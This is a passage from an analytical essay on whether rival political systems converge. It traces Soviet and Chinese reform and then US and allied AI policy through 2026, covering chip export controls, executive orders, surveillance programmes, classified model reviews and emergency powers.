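Soviet officials did not want to converge. In June 1963 the country's leading economics journal attacked the "pseudoscientific theory of the similarity of the two systems", and the party's secretary for ideology, Leonid Ilyichev, called the idea demagogy meant to delude workers with socialist slogans. Soviet economists objected that the theory treated a shareholder-owned corporation and a socialist enterprise as the same kind of property. The official attacks grew harsher after Soviet troops stopped reformers in Czechoslovakia from creating a freer socialism in 1968.

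But critics had to describe the theory in order to attack it in print. Zweynert shows how economists at IMEMO, a Moscow institute that studied capitalist countries, used their refutations to pass the idea on. One of them, Enokh Bregel, quoted eleven lines of Galbraith on the growing similarity of industrial societies without immediately correcting them. Alexander Yakovlev, who had condemned such theories in a 1972 newspaper article, became director of the institute in 1983 and had his researchers study Galbraith. He later became a leading thinker behind perestroika, Mikhail Gorbachev's reform programme, and in 1990 called convergence "an objective fact". Gorbachev avoided the word, although he later credited Sakharov with anticipating his policies.

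Western ideas did influence Soviet reform, but through a small group of officials and scholars rather than through industrialization. They read Western books, kept the ideas alive for twenty years and then came to power. The picture of the West they were imitating was going out of date. Leonid Abalkin, one of Gorbachev's main economic advisers, cited Galbraith as proof that the market was only one sector of a modern Western economy, just when Western governments were selling off state companies. By December 1990 the reformer Alexander Tsipko had concluded that convergence was impossible, because one cannot "unite ice and fire".

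### Half-reforms and the China Deal

Communist governments had tried to use market methods long before Gorbachev. *Communism and Economic Modernization* (Harrison, 2012) traces the idea to 1931, when Stalin's industry chief wanted factories to trade directly with one another and bear their own losses. Stalin would not give up control. Later reforms in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe gave managers or regions more power, but they upset the distribution of income and caused unrest, and ruling parties usually took the power back.

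Ota Šik, who led Czechoslovakia's economic reforms in 1968, explained why such halfway measures failed. If a government lets a factory keep some of its profits but still fixes prices, allows no competitors and covers any losses, the factory can raise its income without serving its customers better. Losses grow, the public blames the reform, and officials who opposed it gain ground. In *Socialism*, Šik (1991) faults Tinbergen above all for overlooking politics. He argues that a thorough reform would have undermined the privileges of the ruling group, which was strong enough to stop it.

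Not reforming slowed economic growth considerably. Harrison cites a comparison of European countries from 1950 to 1973, which finds that Eastern European countries grew 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than Western ones, after adjusting for the East's lower starting incomes. Even so, the Soviet Union matched the United States in strategic weapons. If Soviet rulers cared more about security than living standards, as Harrison suspects, inefficiency put less pressure on them to reform than Tinbergen supposed. The rivalry may therefore have helped prevent the systems from converging. Tinbergen himself said in 1980 that military confrontation had left his theory without practical interest.

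Between 1989 and 1991 communist rule ended in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. Tinbergen expected the countries of Eastern Europe to choose something like Swedish social democracy, but their systems came closer to being absorbed by capitalism than to meeting it halfway. The forecast had also failed in the West, where no ruling party blocked convergence. Rosefielde notes in *Convergence Theory* that Western governments largely abandoned the kind of planning Tinbergen had thought central. Tinbergen and Galbraith had assumed that a trend of the post-war decades was permanent.

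Rosefielde also reports Šik's warning that a blend could replace democracy with authoritarian rule and the welfare state with Stalinist injustice. Nothing in the economics ensured that each side would contribute its best features.

China is the obvious case to compare with this warning. After Mao Zedong's death in 1976, its leaders gradually reached what Harrison calls the "China Deal". Provincial officials competed for promotion by making their regions grow, entrepreneurs with the right political connections could become rich, and hundreds of millions of poor people could move to find work, as long as none of this led to demands for political rights. By 2005 the private sector produced more than the state sector. On Tinbergen's measures China had moved a very long way towards the West, yet the party still stood above the law and could take back whatever it had granted. It has the same power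 over the private companies now building Chinese AI. The result was not the worst of both systems, since the reforms lifted enormous numbers of people out of poverty, but it did show that a ruling party can borrow a rival's economic methods and use the growth to stay in power.

A theory of convergence has to identify what causes convergence and show how that cause would change the institution in question. Galbraith did this for large companies, whose costs and risks give them reasons to plan. He did not similarly explain how planning, or freedom for factory managers, would affect people's ability to remove a government.

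The prediction's weakest assumption was that a complex economy forces rulers to share power with experts. Brzezinski and Huntington argued that computers would make central administration easier and might strengthen the Communist Party. In a hostile review of their book in The New York Review of Books in October 1964, the sociologist Norman Birnbaum complained that they had not asked whether computers could also help an American elite tighten its control. Experts have bargaining power only while rulers need them, so AI that does more of the experts' work would reduce that power in both democracies and autocracies.

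## How did AI become a national security matter in the United States and its allies?

In 1964, Brzezinski, Huntington and Birnbaum were concerned with how a government might use computers at home. By the late 2010s, American officials worried more that a rival would have better computers. Over the next few years, they used that worry to justify steps governments rarely take in peacetime, such as barring a major trading partner from buying a whole class of commercial chips.

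Political scientists call the process of turning an issue into a security matter securitization. In the standard account, from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde's 1998 book *Security*, somebody with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, argues that normal politics is too slow to deal with it, and persuades an audience to accept exceptional measures. Until the audience agrees, the speaker has only made a "securitizing move". The audience's agreement does not prove that the danger is real, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, or that it is imaginary.

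The American chip controls of October 2022 fit the theory fairly well. The speaker was the Biden administration, whose national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said three weeks earlier that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The threat was a Chinese military modernised with AI, and what needed protecting was American national security, which in practice meant a military lead. The audience included Congress, the chip industry and the allies whose companies make chipmaking machines. The exceptional measure was the licensing rules, which *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes as restricting sales to China of chips above set limits on processing power and on the speed of the connections between chips.

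Most of the audience accepted the controls. They had support in both parties, Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own exports of chipmaking machines in 2023, and Nvidia complied while designing weaker chips for Chinese customers. It is less clear that the controls were exceptional. The Commerce Department used an ordinary export-control law and its existing licensing office, although it brought the rules into force before the public could comment on them. The theory assumes a fairly clear break between normal and emergency politics, which American AI policy has seldom had.

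### From China's 2017 plan to the 2024 memorandum

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. That November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told a Washington conference that China would dominate the AI industries by 2030. He was treating China's targets as a forecast, and his company had a stake in the matter, but Congress shared his concern. In 2018 it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. The commission wrote in its final report, in March 2021, that the United States was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era."

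The Chinese plan sped up a change that had already begun. In April 2017, three months before the plan appeared, the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to search drone video, initially to support the fight against Islamic State. American military interest in AI would probably have grown without China, though perhaps more slowly and with less funding.

To measure how American institutions talk about AI, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tagged passages in 25 texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They used 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each appeared and which appeared together. Government texts used both threat language, which names an enemy, demands urgent action and justifies exceptional steps, and risk language, which describes harms that could come from many sources and calls for steady precautions.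 In the commission's 2019 interim report, "militarization" accounted for 10.67% of tagged passages and "regulation" for 3.34%. In President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. Most of the technical organisations wrote about a danger to humanity as a whole, and two of the 25 texts treated AI as an ordinary political issue.

The two texts differ strikingly, but one comes from a defence commission and the other from the White House, so it is hard to tell whether the institution or the party in power explains the difference. The researchers suspect both do. Tone is also a poor guide to policy. The administration that issued the calm 2023 order had imposed the chip controls a year earlier, and the order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider such reporting compatible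 with normal politics, since drug and aircraft makers do something similar, but its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War.

In October 2024 Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI that directed defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the technology faster and to protect American AI companies from foreign spies. An accompanying framework forbade some uses, such as removing humans from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The White House had convinced Congress and foreign governments of AI's importance more thoroughly than it had convinced the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Teddy Collins, who helped write the memorandum, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that people there agreed AI was going to be a very big deal, but then suggested that it might make some existing process 30% faster within 18 months.

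### How the security argument turned against regulation

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order within days of taking office in January 2025, and the White House called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. The fear of losing to China that had justified restrictions on chip exports now also justified lifting restrictions on American developers.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He draws on speeches, congressional hearings and company submissions to identify its three premises, and if any of them is false, the country gives up safety for nothing. The premises are that a burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers down enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

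Abiri's evidence is strongest on whether a lead can last. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from competing models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. But votes on chat answers are a poor measure of how useful a model is for cyberattacks or weapons. A lead of a few months may also be worth having if a country can keep renewing it, as American companies have done so far. Abiri answers the second premise by arguing that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, which is plausible for some rules but not others.

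He also shows how useful the argument was to companies. In a March 2025 submission to the government, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations."

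They were partly successful. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, called for agencies to remove rules that hindered AI, help build data centres faster and promote American systems abroad. But it also called for stricter enforcement of the chip controls and for government testing of frontier models for security risks.

Abiri's method cannot show how many rules would have survived without the talk of China, because technology companies resisted regulation long before anyone described AI as a race. Warnings about China also failed to win enough support for an exceptional measure in one important case. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on regulation of AI by the states as part of a budget bill, and supporters said the country would lose to China without it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

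The National Security Strategy of November 2025 said that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should "drive the world forward", and it treated China largely as an economic competitor. The next month Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie explain the reversal by arguing that Washington never defined which uses of AI it was trying to prevent, so it had no fixed standard for judging proposals to relax the controls. In January 2025 the Commerce Department had issued a framework that sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips. Within four months, under Trump, the department announced that it would withdraw the framework. It cited burdens on industry and harm to diplomacy, but did not discuss the weapons risks that were supposed to justify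 the framework.

### Is the threat real?

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, thinks Washington has been too slow rather than too alarmed. In his view, the Pentagon needed to "get out of bed", not to get a wake-up call. He told ChinaTalk in July 2025 that AI automates both attacks on software and its defence, so the first country to develop this capability gains an advantage that is "significant but perishable". That country can repair its own systems before others attack them, or hide weaknesses in a rival's systems as a deterrent.

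Events have mostly supported him. By June 2026 the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) was describing AI models that could find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help. Gupta and Reddie, critics of the chip controls, report evidence from conventional warfare too, saying that somebody in China built a data set for training a model to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

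The threat is real, but it does not justify every measure taken in response. Controls on the most advanced chips, for example, would not stop models that need little computing power. A model that recognises parts of a ship needs far less than a leading chatbot. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware that Gupta and Reddie put at roughly one fourteenth of the power of an H200 chip. The controls may still slow China's largest models, including those that can attack software, so Gupta and Reddie's examples show only that the controls are incomplete.

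Treating AI as a matter of national security can also protect other countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that makes its AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, which also makes the models harder for terrorists to steal. The benefit shrinks when governments care mainly about beating each other, because each side's precautions alarm the other. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, describes a case of this in which ChatGPT's success worried Beijing and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then worried Washington.

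Even people who accept the threat can disagree about who should decide how much risk to take in meeting it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) draw on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who developed early methods of risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr held that technical experts in a democracy should only estimate risks, and he considered it a sign of autocracy when they decided what risk was acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an AI arms race has let AI companies take over that decision for military systems, at lower safety standards than the nuclear industry had to meet during an actual arms race. Part of their case is that AI has performed poorly in military use, a claim that has become harder to maintain since 2025, but Starr's point about who should decide does not depend on how well the technology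 works.

### Tighter and looser control in 2026

On 21 May 2026 Trump abruptly called off the signing of an executive order on advanced AI. He said that the United States was ahead of China and he was unwilling to risk its lead, according to binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He signed a version on 2 June. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that industry had complained of overregulation, and that the government now asked for a month's rather than 90 days' access to advanced models before publication. Participation is voluntary, and Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) notes that the order expressly rules out using the scheme to require licences for models. Much of the rest of the order concerns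 cyber defence. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) lists instructions to harden government systems and set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can find and repair software flaws.

Both sides of the dispute over the order could appeal to national security. Officials who wanted it feared cyberattacks carried out with advanced models, while Trump cited the US lead over China as his reason for delay. According to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026), the debate inside the administration had gone on for months.

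A few days later Trump issued a memorandum replacing Biden's from 2024. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) accuses rivals of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties" and orders agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. It forbids using AI to censor speech or carry out unlawful surveillance. It also treats American suppliers, like foreign enemies, as a potential threat. It says that no "commercial entity or adversary" may be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend, and it requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

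Observers disagreed about the direction of these documents. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" after a period when companies had been fairly unconstrained. The privacy group EPIC took the opposite view of the memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Both views have some merit because the memorandum gives the government more power over its suppliers but also cancels the 2024 guidance that had limited the government's own use of AI. Officials have 90 days to write a replacement.

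The administration continued to oppose some other regulation. Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. In September Trump ordered officials to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the White House announced an accord with technology executives. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

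| Measure | Danger cited | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | China's military modernisation | Tighter control of exports |
| Executive order, October 2023 | Weapons and cyberattacks | New reporting duties for developers |
| Revocation of that order, January 2025 | Loss of technological leadership | Fewer duties for developers |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Cyberattacks using AI | Voluntary checks on new models |
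| Memorandum, June 2026 | Rivals' military AI, unreliable suppliers | Faster military use, more pressure on contractors |

Officials defended every measure in the table on security grounds, but some tightened state control over AI companies and others loosened it. Judging convergence requires knowing which measures followed warnings about China and whom they affect. Export controls mainly restrict foreign buyers and their suppliers. Cancelling limits on how intelligence agencies may use AI could affect any citizen, yet it attracts much less attention than a ban on chips.

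### Britain, Japan and the European Union

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute had studied weapons and cyberattacks from the start, so the government was mostly changing the name and dropping some subjects, not adding new ones. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". The timing suggests that Britain was moving closer to the United States, and nothing about the change suggests that it was copying China.

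Japan restricts some technology exports on security grounds but regulates AI lightly at home. In 2023 it restricted exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, without naming China as the target. Its 2025 AI law describes the technology as important for national security, but mainly promotes research and use and sets no penalties for companies that fail to cooperate.

The European Union's AI Act treats AI chiefly as a product that might injure people or violate their rights, and it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission has also treated AI as a security matter, listing it in 2023 among the technologies most sensitive for Europe's economic security. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk systems, mainly to reduce costs for business. European deregulation thus depended much less on a Chinese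 military threat, which is a reason to doubt that the threat fully explains American deregulation.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. All three use words such as "safety" and "risk", so the researchers examined which other words appear near them. They moved a window of 15 words along each text and calculated a score for each pair of words:

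NPMI(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ] ÷ ( −ln p(x, y) )

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. A score of 0 means the two words appear together no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always appear together. In the European texts, the word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" (0.517). In the American texts, it was "robustness" (0.383). The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely associated with "stability" (0.242).

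Guo and Zhang also mapped which terms connected each network of words. In Europe these terms concerned procedures for certifying products, in the United States sectors such as education, employment and finance, and in China AI-generated content and its labels. They conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things: in Europe a product to certify, in the United States a system to make reliable, and in China an information service to keep politically stable.

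The American result is weaker than it looks because it seems to rest on one appearance of the word "robustness", right beside "safety". The published count for "robustness" is 15 windows, exactly the number a single occurrence produces as the window slides past it. By comparison, the European link between safety and health rests on 715 shared windows. The American texts also include Biden's 2023 order, which was no longer in force for most of 2025. Official documents may also differ from what agencies do.

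The broader finding is still useful, because anyone who measured convergence by counting shared words would find a lot of it between Brussels and Beijing, even though their rules require very different things. But Guo and Zhang go too far when they infer that the governments cannot be competing over a single asset, since Washington and Beijing could want the same chips even if they mean different things by "safety".

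## Has AI rivalry expanded surveillance, secrecy and emergency powers in democracies?

American agencies can now search far more personal data than they could ten years ago, British police scan faces in the street, and the White House has arranged tests of the most capable AI models under rules it will not publish. Rivalry with China helps to explain the secrecy and some uses of emergency law, but it contributed little to the growth in surveillance.

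### Purchased data and deportation

Phone apps and advertisers record where people go, what they buy and what they read online. Data brokers resell the records to almost anyone who pays, including government agencies. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a customer's location history from a phone company, but intelligence agencies argue that the ruling does not cover data sold commercially. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it had searched location data it bought on Americans' phones five times in two and a half years.

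One likely reason for there being only five searches is that an analyst needs time and a motive to look somebody up. AI weakens both limits because it can go through every phone in a data set, match the movements to other records and suggest people to investigate, so an agency learns much more from the same purchase. Anthropic took this possibility seriously enough to refuse when the Pentagon asked it to drop limits on domestic mass surveillance, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying such data, but the Senate never took up the bill.

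The US government has also begun to combine records it already holds. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified data across departments, citing waste and fraud. Within months the tax agency agreed to give immigration officers the addresses of people they were looking for, and health officials were sharing data on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. A federal judge blocked the tax agency's transfers that November. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) meanwhile agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officers choose whom to deport and track who has left. ICE officers also began using a phone app that identifies people by their faces.

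The dates and targets of these systems suggest that immigration policy drove their adoption. Palantir has supplied ICE with case-management software since 2014, and the large expansion followed an election in which Trump promised mass deportations. Rivalry with China contributed at most indirectly, through the defence contracts that helped Palantir grow.

### Section 702

The most important American surveillance law of the period is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress passed it in 2008 to authorize a modified version of George W. Bush's post-2001 wiretapping. It lets agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. If a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can search for it without a warrant.

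US agencies watch many more foreigners under FISA Section 702 than they did in 2013, while the FBI searches for Americans' data far less often than it did in 2022. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025, nearly four times the 89,138 that the government reported for 2013. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The 2025 figure was about a third higher than the year before, an increase that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called slight.

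Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act expired on 12 June 2026. Congress had extended it in April, as The White House's *Congressional Bill S. 4465 Signed into Law* (2026) records, but could not agree on another extension. Collection continues because a special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and existing approvals stay valid until they run out, as Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The court last approved it on 17 March 2026, so the Brennan Center calculates that collection can go on until March 2027. After that, agencies would generally have to show a judge probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. A week before the law expired, two Republican committee chairmen in the Senate, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary",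 authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

Supporters of the law want Congress to restore it before newly elected members take their seats in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that Congress would pass "a very different 702" early next year. Civil liberties groups want a different version, one that requires a warrant to search Americans' messages. Negotiators had not settled the matter by mid-November.

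Officials defend Section 702 mainly as a way to stop terrorist attacks and catch foreign spies, ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports. Some of those spies work for China, and some try to steal AI technology, so the rivalry adds to the case for the law. But members of both parties defeated even a temporary extension in a month when the president was issuing orders on AI and national security. The defeat is fair evidence against the idea that fear of China is driving American surveillance, although voting no was easier because everyone knew collection would continue.

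### Cameras in Britain and France

British police use live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Parliament has never passed a law specifically allowing it, so the police rely on their general common-law powers, together with data protection and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, chiefly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras. Forces rewrote their policies and kept using the technology. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests as a result, with ten false alerts. The government has since promised to raise the number of camera vans from 10 to 50 and has consulted on a legal framework for the technology.

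Ministers justify the cameras by noting that police have used them to catch violent and sexual offenders. British camera policy treats China mostly as a supplier to avoid. In November 2022 the government told departments to stop installing Chinese-made surveillance cameras at sensitive sites, which changed who makes the cameras but did not reduce surveillance.

France has been more cautious. A law passed in May 2023 for the Paris Olympics let the authorities test software that watches video for eight kinds of event, such as an abandoned bag or a surge in a crowd. The stated reasons were terrorism and crowd safety, and the law prohibits the software from identifying faces. An official evaluation found that the software worked unevenly. When parliament tried to extend the trial in 2025, the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it had little to do with the transport bill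 it was part of, and the government moved it to a bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also barred police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for cases such as an imminent terrorist attack. This ban suggests that European democracies are not copying China's camera surveillance to compete with it.

### The effect of surveillance AI on democracy

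Surveillance unrelated to AI rivalry could still make democracies more like autocracies. The best evidence on this question comes from Martin Beraja, the economist who studied imports of surveillance AI, and his colleagues. One of their studies found that Chinese police forces bought more facial recognition after local protests. Fine weather normally brings out more protesters, but this effect was weaker where the police had already bought more of the technology, so it seems to help an autocracy prevent unrest.

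*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a 2023 working paper, covers 1,636 international deals for AI products. Chinese companies made 201 of the deals for facial recognition and American companies made 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to buy from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. Their institutions also tended to get worse around the time they bought, but those of mature democracies did not.

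The result is only partly reassuring for Britain and France. The deals date from before 2022, when software could recognise a face but could not read a person's messages and summarise their opinions. The result for mature democracies also applies only to countries whose courts and legislatures already work, because that is what makes them count as mature. It is less reassuring for countries where those institutions are weakening, which may start to behave like the weak democracies in the sample.

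### Secret tests of AI models

Secrecy has grown most visibly around the US government's review of new models. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a classified process for measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The order gave officials 60 days to write a framework for this voluntary review.

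The White House finished its AI framework on time but would not publish it or say who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The tests and the threshold are classified. The framework itself apparently is not, but an official said that "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the main contents, based on accounts from people who attended briefings. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download, and applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, neither of which it defines clearly. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment where only some employees may use it and a detailed log records everyone who opens it. Companies that the White House did not invite received no official information. The framework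 was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether it allowed companies to share models with foreign governments.

Keeping the tests secret is reasonable because a published test could help attackers and would let companies train their models to pass it. These reasons do not apply to the rules on who reviews a model and what happens if the reviewers object. If those rules are secret, companies cannot contest them and Congress cannot easily judge whether officials are following them.

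The review's voluntary status is also doubtful. Just Security argued that the order cites no law that would let the government require licences, so courts would quickly block any attempt to require them. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department instead used its export-control powers to tell Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It apparently did this after another company warned that foreign adversaries could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable. Later in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to customers the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that it did so under pressure from the administration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result an involuntary licensing system in all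 but name.

AI rivalry gave the government reasons both to tighten and to loosen the policy. Fear of foreign attackers favoured tighter checks, although the order mentions "adversaries" without naming China. But concern for the American lead had already shortened the review, and Stratfor warned that the June restrictions could help Chinese companies. Nobody has given a security reason for withholding the unclassified parts, so convenience may be a better explanation for that decision than rivalry with China.

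### Military programmes and company secrets

Military use of AI is even more secret. Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security orders officials to write a classified annex, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and Biden's 2024 memorandum also had one. Both presidents justified faster military adoption largely by citing competition with foreign powers, and AI rivalry is the most likely main cause here. Outsiders cannot measure how much the classified programmes have grown, so an estimate based on public documents could be badly wrong.

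AI companies have become more secretive as well. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition and safety. By 2025 Google DeepMind was delaying some research papers for six months, and OpenAI was restricting which employees could see its most sensitive projects, a policy it tightened after DeepSeek's success. Theft is a real risk for these companies. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China.

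Still, much of this would have happened without China. OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret when its main rivals were other American companies. Congress also has not applied to AI the rule it set for nuclear weapons in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about their design secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. Some lawmakers have instead required disclosure. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm, and the EU requires companies to publish summaries of their training data.

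### Emergency powers

Emergency powers let an executive act quickly on matters that would normally need new legislation. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, arguing partly that technological leadership depends on reliable power. Three days later he told business leaders at Davos that he would use emergency declarations to get power plants for AI built quickly. In April he again cited demand from AI data centres in an order on the electricity grid. From May the Energy Department used a section of the Federal Power Act meant for grid emergencies to keep ageing coal plants open, renewing the orders every 90 days.

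AI gave Trump one argument for a policy he already had. He had campaigned on producing more oil, gas and coal, and his emergency declaration left wind and solar power out of its definition of energy. Wind and solar are two of the fastest sources to build, so excluding them suggests he wanted more than extra electricity for data centres. In February 2025 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against ending the emergency.

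Biden used emergency law against China more directly. In August 2023 he declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, because American money and expertise were helping China to develop sensitive technology. Under the resulting rules, which took effect in January 2025, Americans may not invest in Chinese AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This measure clearly resulted from AI rivalry, and it restricts investors rather than the public. In December 2025, more than two years after the declaration, Congress passed its own law on such investments, which gave the emergency measure ordinary democratic approval.

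Other emergency powers have had less effect on AI. Biden used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report large training runs, but the requirement lasted only until January 2025. His administration also proposed making cloud companies identify foreign customers who train large models, but left office without finishing the rule. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The same month, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency economic powers law does not let a president impose tariffs, which shows that judges will still limit emergency powers even when a president calls the matter urgent.

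The most serious use of emergency powers in a rich democracy in these years was unrelated to AI. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law after a long fight with the opposition-controlled legislature, which voted it down within hours.

### Sorting the measures by cause

| Measure | Legal basis | Main cause | Part played by AI rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| US purchases of personal data | Agencies' view that no warrant is needed | Terrorism and crime | Little |
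| Pooling of US government records | Executive order, 2025 | Immigration and domestic politics | Little |
| ICE's deportation systems | Immigration law | Immigration | Indirect, through suppliers |
| Section 702 | 2008 law, now expired | Terrorism and foreign spying | Little |
| Live facial recognition in Britain | Common law | Crime | None apparent |
| Video analysis in France | 2023 Olympics law | Terrorism and crowd safety | None apparent |
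| Secret tests and unpublished framework | Executive order, 2026 | Cyberattacks | Considerable, in both directions |
| Limits on foreigners' use of Fable and Mythos | Export-control law | Cyberattacks by adversaries | Considerable |
| Classified military AI | Presidential memoranda | AI rivalry | Main cause |
| Secrecy at AI companies | Contracts and trade-secret law | Commercial competition | Some |
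| Energy emergency | National Emergencies Act | Domestic politics | Some |
| Reporting duty for developers, 2023–25 | Defense Production Act | Dangers of AI itself | Little |
| Ban on investing in Chinese AI | Emergency economic powers | AI rivalry | Main cause |

AI rivalry is the main cause of two of the thirteen measures and an important cause of two more. None of those four lets a government watch its own citizens, though classified military programmes might do so without outsiders knowing. This count gives a deportation system the same weight as a ban on some investments. If the measures were weighted by their effect on ordinary people, those with domestic causes would account for an even larger share.

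The estimate would rise if it included the effect of competition on the technology itself. Competition between companies, as well as countries, has made AI better and cheaper much faster than it otherwise would have, and agencies can use it for purposes unrelated to China. Nobody has measured that effect. A truce between Washington and Beijing would not take the technology away, and ICE and the British police would have no reason to stop using it.

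## How far do democracies now direct their AI industries?

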